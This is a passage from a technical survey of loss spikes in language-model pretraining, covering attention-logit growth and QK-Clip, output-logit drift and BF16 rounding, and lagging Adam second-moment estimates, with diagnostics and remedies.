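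Most versions of QK-norm multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains, which can grow and weaken the protection. In *DriveZero* (2026), a report on a driving model, the largest query-key product reached 5,125 despite QK-norm. Growing gains are a likely reason, so they are worth logging.

Second, some models normalise all the heads of a layer together. This fixes the total length of the heads' queries and keys, but not each head's share. In the extreme case, where one of $H$ heads has the entire length, its queries and keys are each $\sqrt{H}$ times longer than under separate normalisation, and its logit limit rises to $H\sqrt{d_h}$. With 32 heads and $d_h = 128$, the limit is 362 instead of 11.3. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) also derives that joint normalisation does not fix the length for each head, and adds that a head with less than an equal share has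 compressed logits.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this weakness in a 7-billion-parameter configuration trained with Muon and layer-wide normalisation, where attention logits kept growing in a few heads. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth, with all other training settings unchanged. The report attributes the growth to Muon updating all heads in a matrix together while layer-wide normalisation controls only their combined scale. Wortsman and colleagues, using AdamW, had also found that separate normalisation gave slightly better results.

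QK-norm adds a calculation to every attention layer. *IMU-1* (2026) reduces this overhead by building the normalisation into its FlashAttention kernel. A harder problem is that QK-norm does not fit every architecture. Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2 uses, saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of full keys and values. The trained model never computes the full keys when it generates text, so QK-norm cannot be applied to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) avoids this problem with an architecture that applies RMSNorm directly to the queries and the stored key-value entries, and reports that this prevents exploding logits.

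QK-norm, like any normalisation, shrinks the query matrix's gradients as the norm of the unnormalised queries grows, even when the softmax has not saturated. A falling gradient norm in that matrix is therefore weak evidence of attention collapse in a model with QK-norm.

### QK-Clip and the Kimi K2 run

The Kimi Team wanted to train with Muon because models learned more from the same data with it than with AdamW, but attention logits exploded more often with Muon. In a test model with 53 billion total parameters and 9 billion active per token, the largest logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps.

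*Kimi K2* offers a hypothesis for the difference. Adam's updates to a matrix are large in a few directions and small in the rest, while Muon's are equally large in all of them, so a Muon update may be more likely to strengthen a direction that is already strong in the weights. Attention logits depend on the product of two weight matrices, so any such growth compounds. The team found that Muon spread a 16-billion-parameter model's weights more evenly across directions than Adam did, but it has not directly tested the rest of the hypothesis.

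Its remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after the optimizer step. For each head $h$ whose largest logit exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm computes

$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}$$

and rescales that head's query and key matrices:

$$W^h_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W^h_q, \qquad W^h_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W^h_k$$

If the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25 and both matrices shrink by half. The same input would then give a largest logit of 100, apart from the effect of the optimizer step. The rescaling does not change the loss or gradient of the current step. MuonClip is the Kimi Team's name for the combination of Muon, weight decay, a matching rule for update sizes, and QK-Clip.

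Latent attention needs a small adjustment because its logits have two parts, one for content and one for the tokens' positions:

$$q\cdot k = q^C\cdot k^C + q^R\cdot k^R$$

All heads share the positional key $k^R$, so shrinking it for one head would affect the others. QK-Clip therefore scales $q^C$ and $k^C$ by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$ each, scales $q^R$ by $\gamma_h$, and leaves $k^R$ unchanged. This scales both parts of the logit by $\gamma_h$.

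Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with $\tau = 100$. Its largest logit quickly rose to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, then fell to a stable range on its own. QK-Clip activated at least once on 12.7% of heads (roughly 500 of 3,904) in the first 70,000 steps, and never activated after that. The team reports no loss spikes in the whole run and plots the unsmoothed loss at every step.

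The record is impressive, but it can't show how many spikes QK-Clip prevented, because nobody trained the same model without it. The record is also hard to compare with K2-Horizon's, which includes jumps barely visible on a plot.

There is some evidence on how QK-Clip affects model quality. The Kimi Team trained two models, each with 3 billion total parameters, one with QK-Clip at a strict threshold of 30 and one without. Their loss curves were nearly the same, and the team found no significant drop in benchmark performance. *Controlling changes to attention logits* compared QK-Clip with other methods across learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.0003, QK-Clip performed about as well as the alternatives, with QK-norm slightly ahead, but it was unstable at high learning rates.

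QK-Clip multiplies all of a head's logits by $\gamma_h$, so reducing a logit of 400 to 100 also reduces an ordinary logit of 4 to 1 and spreads the head's attention more widely. If QK-Clip runs from the start, it corrects logits soon after they pass the threshold, so each correction is small. Switching it on late is riskier. With a threshold of 100, it would shrink the logits of Qwen2.5's most extreme head by a factor of 48 in one step.

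Like gradient clipping, QK-Clip alters the logs used for later diagnosis. The largest logit will stay near the threshold whether training is pushing it up weakly or strongly, so teams should also log $\gamma_h$ and the number of heads clipped at each step.

More recent models have also changed Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits the query and key matrices by head before applying Muon, so that each head gets its own update. It reports better results than with ordinary Muon, and says that GLM 5 and Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, confirmed the benefit. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* attributes logit growth to coupling between heads, which this split removes, though it sets no limit on the logits.

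### Testing the diagnosis

Limiting the logits can also test whether they are responsible for a failure. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) did this in small runs in which low-precision attention was about to collapse. When the largest attention score passed 30, the researchers applied one of several interventions, each with four random seeds. QK-Clip with a threshold of 30 rescued all four runs, and their final losses were within 0.007 of those of runs with QK-norm. A soft cap, which replaces each score $s$ with

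$$c\,\tanh(s/c)$$

also rescued all four, both with $c = 30$ and with $c = 8$. Another intervention changed the softmax calculation but left the scores unlimited. Those runs ended with losses between 8.2 and 9.4, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 for the QK-norm runs.

The failed intervention makes this result convincing because it shows that not just any change at that moment would have saved the runs. A soft cap is useful for such a test because it needs no change to the weights. As a permanent remedy it is weaker, because, as *Kimi K2* points out, the dot products of queries and keys can keep growing before the cap is applied.

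A team can run a similar test on a suspect run by resuming twice from a checkpoint saved before the logits began to rise, once with a cap on the logits and once without. If only the capped run stays stable, logit growth is the likely cause. The uncapped run is essential because restarting alone sometimes makes a spike disappear. If both runs fail while the logits stay ordinary, the failure has another cause.

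## Checking for growing output logits

If a run fails while its attention logits stay normal, the output logits are the next thing to check, especially if it fails late in training. Wortsman and colleagues saw output logits diverge towards the end of training, whereas they could already identify an unstable run from its attention logits at step 2,000. In a model of 2.4 million parameters with a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative. Without weight decay, the problem occurred at every model size they tested.

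### Why the mean logit drifts

The final layer stores one vector $e_i$, an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The token's logit is $z_i = e_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. If $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the gradient of the loss for each embedding is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

The probabilities sum to one, and so do the labels, so the gradients cancel over the vocabulary:

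$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - \sum_i y_i\Big) h = 0$$

The embedding gradients sum to zero, and plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each one, so it moves individual embeddings but does not change their mean $\mu$. The same holds with momentum, because running averages of these gradients also sum to zero.

Adam breaks the balance by dividing each entry of the averaged gradient by its own $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that an output embedding's second moment is roughly proportional to how often its token occurs. Suppose a vocabulary has one common token and two tokens 100 times rarer, with averaged gradients of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 in one coordinate. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.1 for the common token, it is 0.01 for the rare ones. Gradient descent moves the three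 embeddings by 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01 times the learning rate, so their mean doesn't move. Adam moves them by 0.2, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, so their mean moves by −0.6 times the learning rate.

The mean logit is $\bar z = \mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the mean output embedding and $h$ is the hidden state. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so most of its gradients push its embedding away from $h$, and Adam enlarges those steps. This is probably why the logits drift downwards.

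The drift accumulates over training. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's 125-million-parameter models, the length of $\mu$ was 1.10 after a run of 5 billion tokens and 2.14 after a run of 20 billion. Their modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, gives all output embeddings the same averaged second moment, which restores the zero sum. With it, the length after 20 billion tokens was 0.11. In a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam only about halved the shift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the rest came from sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings.

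### Why the gradient norm does not show the drift

In exact arithmetic, this drift does no harm. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The probabilities do not change, so neither does the loss or the gradient $(p_i - y_i)h$ of each output embedding. The gradient that the final layer passes back to the rest of the model also stays the same. If every embedding moves by $\mu$, then

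$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)(e_i + \mu) = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,e_i + \mu \underbrace{\sum_i (p_i - y_i)}_{0}$$

Every earlier layer receives its gradient through $h$, so the mean logit could fall from 0 to −300 without changing the global or per-layer gradient norm. This assumes that the loss is plain cross-entropy. A z-loss depends on the shift common to all logits, so it adds a small signal to the gradient.

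### What rounding does to shifted logits

BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. For numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the gap is $2^{e-7}$. FP32 has 24 significant digits, so its gaps are 65,536 times smaller.

| Size of the logit | Gap in BF16 | Gap in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0000001 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.000002 |
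| 128 to 256 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 256 to 512 | 2 | 0.00003 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | 0.0001 |

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are 0.9 and 0. The first has a probability of 71%. If both logits shift by −300, they become −299.1 and −300. BF16 can represent only even numbers in this range, so both round to −300 and each token gets 50%. If the first token is the correct one, the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.69 nats. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Logits of 1.5 and 0 shift to −298.5 and −300, which round to −298 and −300, and the first token's probability rises from 82% to 88%.

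Softmax code subtracts the largest logit before applying the exponential, but the matrix multiplication has already rounded the logits by then. Neither the subtraction nor converting the logits to FP32 restores the lost digits.

The harm depends on the size of the common shift relative to the differences between logits. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues, in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, measure this with the ratio

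$$r = \frac{|\bar z|}{\sigma_z}$$

where $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary. If the mean is −300 and the standard deviation is 3, then $r$ is 100. The typical rounding error is about $2/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.58, which is a fifth of the standard deviation. In their runs, the error relative to $\sigma_z$ rose with $r$ at every learning rate they tested.

### The time-bomb experiments

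Chen and colleagues investigated whether this rounding causes the late failures they call time-bomb spikes. They used QK-norm in every run to rule out attention logit growth, and they left out weight decay in the time-bomb experiments because it delays the failure. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At the higher rates, the output logits grew much faster late in training, and several of those runs failed.

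They then trained smaller models, with 28 million parameters, on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the final layer:

- **FP32** stores the layer's weights and multiplies them in 32 bits.
- **BF16 mixed**, the usual choice for large models, stores the weights in FP32 but multiplies in BF16.
- **BF16 true** also stores the weights and the optimizer's averages in BF16.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the BF16 true runs failed before the BF16 mixed runs did, while the FP32 runs stayed stable to the end. Lower precision also led to failure at lower learning rates. The table shows how many of five random seeds failed, with a dash for unreported settings.

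| Peak learning rate | FP32 | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

To measure the rounding error directly, Chen and colleagues regularly recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same hidden states and took the root mean square of the difference. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, and the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities grew with it.

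The best evidence comes from the FP32 runs, where the output logits also grew but the loss didn't rise. Large logits alone were therefore not enough to cause the failure. The comparison between the two BF16 settings is harder to interpret because storing weights in BF16 also loses updates that are too small to change a rounded weight.

The experiments have clear limits. A learning rate of 0.1 is about 700 times the peak rate of the largest K2-Horizon model, and even 0.003, the lowest rate at which any seed failed, is about 20 times that peak. The precision tests used only the 28-million-parameter models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. The results also depend on training length, because when they trained the small model for 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before serious problems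 appeared.

### Rounding inside the loss

A separate rounding error can occur even when the logits themselves are accurate. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe what happens when the model is very sure of the correct token $t$. They define its margin over all the other tokens as

$$m = z_t - \log\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}$$

The probability of the correct token is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. In BF16, $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds about 5.5, a probability of 99.6%. In FP32, this happens at about 16.6. The correct token's gradient then becomes zero, but the other tokens keep their small positive gradients. The gradients no longer sum to zero, so the mean embedding would drift even without Adam.

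*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this drift can reinforce itself. The mean output embedding moves in the opposite direction to the mean hidden state, the mean hidden state moves further away from the mean embedding, and both grow exponentially. In small models trained on simple tasks, this causes the slingshot spikes that Karlov and Kravatskiy tried to predict. Computing the loss in 64 bits removed these spikes. Liu and colleagues found that in more practical tasks, the same error may make the parameters grow rapidly without producing a visible spike.

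Chen and colleagues tested whether this error also causes time-bomb spikes by using Barron and colleagues' corrected loss at a learning rate of 0.1. With BF16 true, all five seeds still failed, but later. With BF16 mixed, none of the five failed within 16 billion tokens, although their logits and rounding errors kept growing. If rounded logits were the whole cause, correcting the loss calculation should not have helped so much with BF16 mixed. Both errors probably contribute, and the BF16 mixed runs might have failed had they continued.

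Rounding in attention's backward pass can break a similar zero sum, but that fault has its own symptoms.

### Fast spikes and normalisation gains

Output logits can also swing abruptly. Chen and colleagues saw this in models whose RMSNorm layers had no learned gains. They trained five pairs of 162-million-parameter models. The models in each pair shared a random seed and differed only in whether they had gains. All five models without gains had fast loss spikes along with large swings in the mean logit, while the five with gains trained smoothly.

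A few tokens accounted for most of the height of these spikes. In the worst case, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" but gave an unrelated word fragment a logit of 782, and the loss on the correct token was 610 nats. Replacing the preceding token with a comma cut the loss to 12.7 nats and the standard deviation of the logits from 122 to 7. Unlike adding the same constant to every logit, such a wide spread changes the predictions even in exact arithmetic.

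Most current models have learned gains, which make this kind of spike less likely. The gains do not prevent slow drift, which occurred in the time-bomb experiments even though all the models had them.

### Output logit growth in an 8-billion-parameter model

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, met a similar problem at a realistic scale and learning rate. Its 8-billion-parameter model had trained on almost 5 trillion tokens with few spikes. The team then lowered the learning rate further in a side run, from 0.00017 to 0.000017 over about 100 billion tokens. The training loss fell at first and then slowly rose. Neither resetting the optimizer's state nor removing weight decay helped.

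The team eventually tracked norms throughout the model, found that the final layer was exploding, and fixed it by adding a z-loss. According to *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the team's log of the episode, the final layer's gradient exploded well before the loss rose, and only once the learning rate was low. Tracking each layer's gradient norm would therefore have given useful warning in this run.

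This seems to conflict with the derivation above, in which a common shift leaves every gradient unchanged. A growing hidden state could explain it. The final layer's gradient is $(p_i - y_i)h$, so if the gain of the last normalisation layer doubles, the gradient doubles for the same predictions. Rounding errors in the probabilities could also enlarge the gradient. Z-loss worked on this real run, but Marin did not test the final layer at higher precision, so we don't know whether rounding was the cause.

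### What to log

| Quantity | How to obtain it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | Dot product of $\mu$ and $h$ | The common shift |
| Standard deviation or norm of the logits | From the full logits, on a sample of positions | Whether growth is more than a common shift |
| Logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log Z$ | The loss code already computes it | Drift, at almost no cost |
| Rounding error | Difference between a sample of logits and a 32-bit recomputation | Damage to the differences between logits |
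| Final-layer gradient norm and last normalisation gain | Group norms | Growth of the kind seen in the Marin run |

The mean logit is cheap because the code can compute $\mu$ once and reuse it at every position. The logit norm combines the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\|z\|^2 = V\left(\bar z^2 + \sigma_z^2\right)$$

If the logit norm rises while the standard deviation of the logits stays level, the logits are all shifting by the same amount. If the standard deviation rises too, the model's predictions are becoming more extreme.

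A common shift of −300 also lowers $\log Z$ by exactly 300. When all the logits are near zero, as at the start of many runs, $\log Z$ is about $\log V$, or 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Z-loss should bring $\log Z$ near zero and keep it there, which requires a mean logit of about −10.8 or lower, so a moderately negative mean is normal in a run that uses z-loss.

The norm of the final layer's weights can be a misleading indicator of logit growth. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* found that, in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, z-loss increased this norm considerably while reducing the last normalisation layer's gain. The logits depend on both, so measuring the logits directly is safer.

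### Comparing the remedies

The z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \lambda \log^2 Z, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_z}{\partial z_i} = 2\lambda\, p_i \log Z$$

The gradients of the z-loss penalty, $\lambda \log^2 Z$, with respect to the logits sum to $2\lambda \log Z$ over the vocabulary, so they counteract any shift common to all the logits that moves $\log Z$ away from zero. With the usual coefficient, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the penalty is 9 nats at $\log Z = -300$, so teams should log it separately from the cross-entropy.

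Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, remove the drift itself. After every optimizer step, they subtract the mean from each output embedding:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \mu$$

The mean logit is then always zero, and the differences between logits stay the same. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the model's predictions or training, so any gain in stability is further evidence that rounding matters.

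The experiments compared several remedies at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The sensitivity in the table is the average amount by which the final loss exceeded the best loss, for models with 221 million parameters and separate input and output embeddings. The extra training time is reported for five model sizes and was smallest for the largest models.

| Remedy | Sensitivity (nats) | Extra training time |
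|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | – |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | None |
| z-loss | 0.109 | 0.8% to 6.4% |
| Soft cap on the logits | 0.073 | 0.7% to 10% |
| Mean-centring | 0.061 | 0.3% to 0.6% |

Mean-centring has no coefficient to tune, whereas training with z-loss diverged badly at a coefficient of 100 and worked best at 0.1, a thousand times the usual value. Stollenwerk and colleagues rank mean-centring and the soft cap equally, ahead of z-loss, but caution against reading much into small differences because the divergence is partly random.

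Chen and colleagues instead propose training the final layer by gradient descent with momentum and the rest of the model with AdamW. This saves memory because it stores one fewer running average for that layer, but it needs its own learning rate and a high momentum of 0.99. They compared it with the alternatives in 404-million-parameter models without learned gains. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final losses were 3.16 with z-loss, 3.17 with mean-centring, 3.19 with momentum and 3.30 with AdamW alone. At 0.3, only the momentum version remained stable, with a loss of 3.17.

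All three remedies prevented time-bomb spikes in the 28-million-parameter models and limited the rounding error, but with BF16 true, the momentum version learned more slowly and ended with a noticeably higher loss. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) remove the common direction from the final layer's updates, a related approach that reduced output logit growth in a model similar to Gemma 3 1B.

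Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision reduces rounding error directly, but it takes the most time and memory. FP32 multiplication is much slower than BF16 on current hardware, and the final layer is one of the largest multiplications in the model. For a batch of 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the logits alone would take about 26 gigabytes across all devices, twice as much as in BF16. The logits also continue to drift, although they can grow far larger in FP32 before causing problems.

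For most runs, z-loss or mean-centring is the sensible choice. Marin saw no effect of z-loss on the loss or evaluation scores of its 1.4-billion-parameter models and now uses it by default. The advantage of momentum on the final layer is clearest at learning rates far above those used in large runs, so the extra tuning it needs is harder to justify in such runs.

### Testing the diagnosis

Mean-centring should make no difference unless rounding matters, so it can also serve as a test. A team can run the same paired test as for attention logits, with mean-centring in place of the logit cap. If only the centred run stays stable, rounding of the drifted logits probably caused the other run's instability.

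The test is harder to interpret if the model shares its input and output embeddings, because centring then changes the inputs too. Z-loss, a soft cap or weight decay on the final layer also makes training depend on the shift common to all logits. In those cases, the team can instead compare a 32-bit final layer with the usual one.

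## Checking for a lagging second-moment estimate in Adam

A run can also spike while both kinds of logit look normal, because Adam can make its steps too large. Adam divides each update by the square root of the second-moment estimate, a running average of past squared gradients. If the gradients change faster than this average, Adam divides by an outdated value. *K2-Horizon* lists this lag among the known links to loss spikes, along with aggressive learning-rate schedules.

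### The limit on the step size

Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,\theta^2$, the curvature is 100, so the learning rate limit is 0.02. The table starts from $\theta = 1$.

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies $\theta$ by | Size of $\theta$ after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
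| 0.021 | −1.1 | 117 |

Momentum raises the limit. An overshooting parameter has gradients of alternating sign, which largely cancel in Adam's first moment. What remains is a fraction $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of the gradient, or 1/19 when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The sharpness can therefore be 19 times higher:

$$\lambda_{\max} < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

Adam also divides the step by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, which has the same effect as dividing the curvature. For a single parameter with curvature $s$, the condition becomes

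$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} < \frac{38}{\eta}$$

With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ must stay above about 0.0026. In a model with many parameters, the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by dividing each row of the second-derivative matrix $H$ by the corresponding parameter's $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$. It can rise because the loss gets sharper or because the second-moment estimate shrinks.

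### The edge of stability

Neural networks often train at this limit. Under gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there while the loss keeps falling, a regime called the edge of stability. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found the same behaviour in Adam. When they trained image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, the preconditioned sharpness settled near $38/\eta$.

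The ordinary sharpness did not settle. At a small learning rate, Cohen and colleagues observed a repeating cycle. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit, the parameters oscillated, and the gradients grew. The large gradients raised the second-moment estimate, which brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit and let Adam move into even sharper regions. At a larger learning rate, the run escaped to a flatter region instead.

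In minibatch training the preconditioned sharpness stayed lower, especially with small batches. In translation transformers trained with a 40,000-step warmup, the limit fell as the learning rate rose, and the preconditioned sharpness fell with it. In a transformer that normalised after each sub-layer, a less stable design, both the sharpness and the loss spiked towards the end of warmup.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) extends the evidence to larger models, reporting rising sharpness and the edge of stability in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

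Training at the limit is thus normal. In the small transformer that Farid trained by gradient descent, the largest eigenvalues exceeded the limit, but the curvature along the actual step equaled it. A spike requires a lasting violation of the limit, which an outdated second-moment estimate can cause.

### How the estimate falls behind

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, first posted in June 2025, demonstrates this on the simple loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Gradient descent converges smoothly on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spikes even at rates far below that. The curvature is always 1, so a change in the shape of the loss can't cause the spikes.

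As $\theta$ approaches zero, the gradients shrink and the second-moment estimate $\hat v$ decays. This raises the ratio $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v}$ to about 38, and the loss spikes. A lower learning rate only means that $\hat v$ has to fall further before the spike.

In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the preconditioned curvature crossed the limit at step 782. The gradients began to grow but were still too small to affect the second-moment average, which kept decaying until step 845. Over those 63 steps, $\sqrt{v}$ would have fallen by about 27%, enough to put the curvature 37% above the limit. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the estimate reacted immediately and the run had only small oscillations.

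The paper describes the same sequence in neural networks:

1. The loss falls normally.
2. Gradients in some layers shrink, and their second-moment estimates decay.
3. The preconditioned sharpness passes the limit, the gradient turns towards the sharpest direction, and the loss rises.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise the estimate.
5. The preconditioned sharpness falls back below the limit, and the loss recovers.

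The turn in the third stage explains a short delay. For a gradient-descent step, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

which is positive when

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

The quantity $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ is the curvature along the gradient. If the gradient points mostly along flat directions, the loss can keep falling even after the largest eigenvalue has passed the threshold. For Adam, the paper replaces $H$ with the preconditioned matrix and includes the momentum factor, so the threshold is still $2/\eta$. In a small network, the largest eigenvalue passed this threshold at step 179, but the spike came at step 184, when $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ also passed it.

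Under gradient descent, $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ exceeding the threshold is almost the same thing as the loss rising at the next step, so it gives little warning of a spike, even though the paper calls it a predictor. Its match with spikes is still good evidence for the mechanism.

### How $\beta_2$ changes the step

When gradients are zero, the second-moment estimate halves every $\ln 2/\ln(1/\beta_2)$ steps, which is about 693 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 14 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$. A lower $\beta_2$ therefore has the advantage that the estimate rises faster when gradients grow, though it also falls faster when they shrink, which could be dangerous.

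In the earlier example, a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and then jumps to 10. The table shows how large Adam's steps are after the jump, relative to the step size before it, if the gradient stays at 10 and $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

| Steps since the jump | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

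The first moment catches up within a few dozen steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the second moment takes thousands of steps, and meanwhile the updates are up to five times too large. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, they are at most about 11% too large. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) also studies the mismatch between the two averages' memory lengths as the factor that governs these spikes.

### Evidence from transformers

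*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* tests the mechanism on an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 synthetic sequences with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the second-moment estimates of the embeddings and the attention value matrices shrank to 0.999003 times their previous value at each step.

That is very close to $\beta_2$. If the average squared gradient is a fraction $x$ of the estimate, each update multiplies the estimate by $\beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)x$, so $x$ was about 0.003. The gradients in these groups had fallen to roughly 5% of the size that Adam's estimate still reflected.

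Batch noise made $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ fluctuate, so the researchers took its minimum over three consecutive steps, $t-1$, $t$ and $t+1$. This minimum exceeded the threshold at all seven spikes and at no other time. Because it includes the value from step $t+1$, it can confirm that a spike has begun but can't predict one. Retraining with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ mitigated the spikes.

The larger test trained a LLaMA-style model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss spiked several times despite gradient clipping at 1.0. In the one spike examined in detail, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, the gradient norms of certain layers shrank before $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ exceeded the threshold. Runs with $\beta_2$ at 0.9 and 0.85 had fewer spikes.

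This fall in some layers' gradient norms is the signature of a lagging estimate, and it can easily go unnoticed in the global norm. It also helps explain why clipping doesn't prevent the spike. A gradient that has shrunk to a small fraction of its earlier size can grow many times over before the total norm reaches the clipping threshold of 1.

The comparison of $\beta_2$ values is the strongest evidence that the second moment matters in language models, but it doesn't establish that a lagging estimate causes most spikes in today's large runs. Many of those runs use $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which the 187-million-parameter test did not include, and according to the paper, the lag and the shape of the loss probably act together at large scale. Most of the paper's curvature measurements also used the gradient of the full dataset, which is impossible to compute in pretraining.

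Work on vision-language models provides independent support. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* found that spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates, and that lowering $\beta_2$ eliminated them. It traced the spikes to an outdated second-moment estimate in the layer that embeds image patches. It credited Shazeer and Stern, who introduced the optimizer Adafactor in 2018, with first recognising the problem, though they saw instability only without warmup.

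### Molybog and colleagues' account

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, also start from shrinking gradients in early layers but describe a different failure. They studied Meta models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The largest had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones, and the two smaller models had none.

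In their account, a layer's gradients shrink far below $\epsilon$, so the layer almost stops moving. Its gradient then barely changes from one step to the next, particularly because a very large batch contains little noise. The gradients of the layer are now strongly correlated over time. For nearly every parameter, the first moment is about as large as the square root of the second, and the ratio

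$$r = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

is close to 1 or −1. The update stays near zero only because $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator.

The other layers keep changing, and eventually a batch produces gradients larger than $\epsilon$ in the stalled layer. All its parameters then take nearly full-sized steps at once, each following only the sign of its own gradient. Such a step lowers the loss only if

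$$\eta < \frac{2\,\overline{|g|}}{\kappa}$$

where $\overline{|g|}$ is the average absolute gradient entry and $\kappa$ is the curvature along the step. With entries of $10^{-8}$ and the largest model's learning rate of about $2\times10^{-5}$, $\kappa$ would have to be below 0.001. If the loss rises instead, the gradients grow further and set off a chain reaction. It ends once the gradients vary so much that they are no longer correlated.

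The theory could also explain an observation from PaLM's training. The PaLM team prevented each spike by restarting about 100 steps before it and skipping 200 to 500 batches, yet the skipped batches caused no trouble when the model saw them later. Molybog and colleagues suggest that a batch can cause a spike only if a layer has already stalled.

Their measurements fit this sequence. In the 546-billion-parameter model, the gradient norms of four layers were well below $10^{-8}$ before two spikes, and the early layers' gradients jumped one step before the loss did. In some layers of the larger models, the values of $r$ clustered around two opposite peaks, a pattern that never appeared in the models without spikes. But the researchers did not test the theory by changing $\epsilon$ or $\beta_2$ and rerunning the training, and the largest model also differed from the others in depth, batch size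 and learning rate.

| | Lagging estimate | Molybog and colleagues |
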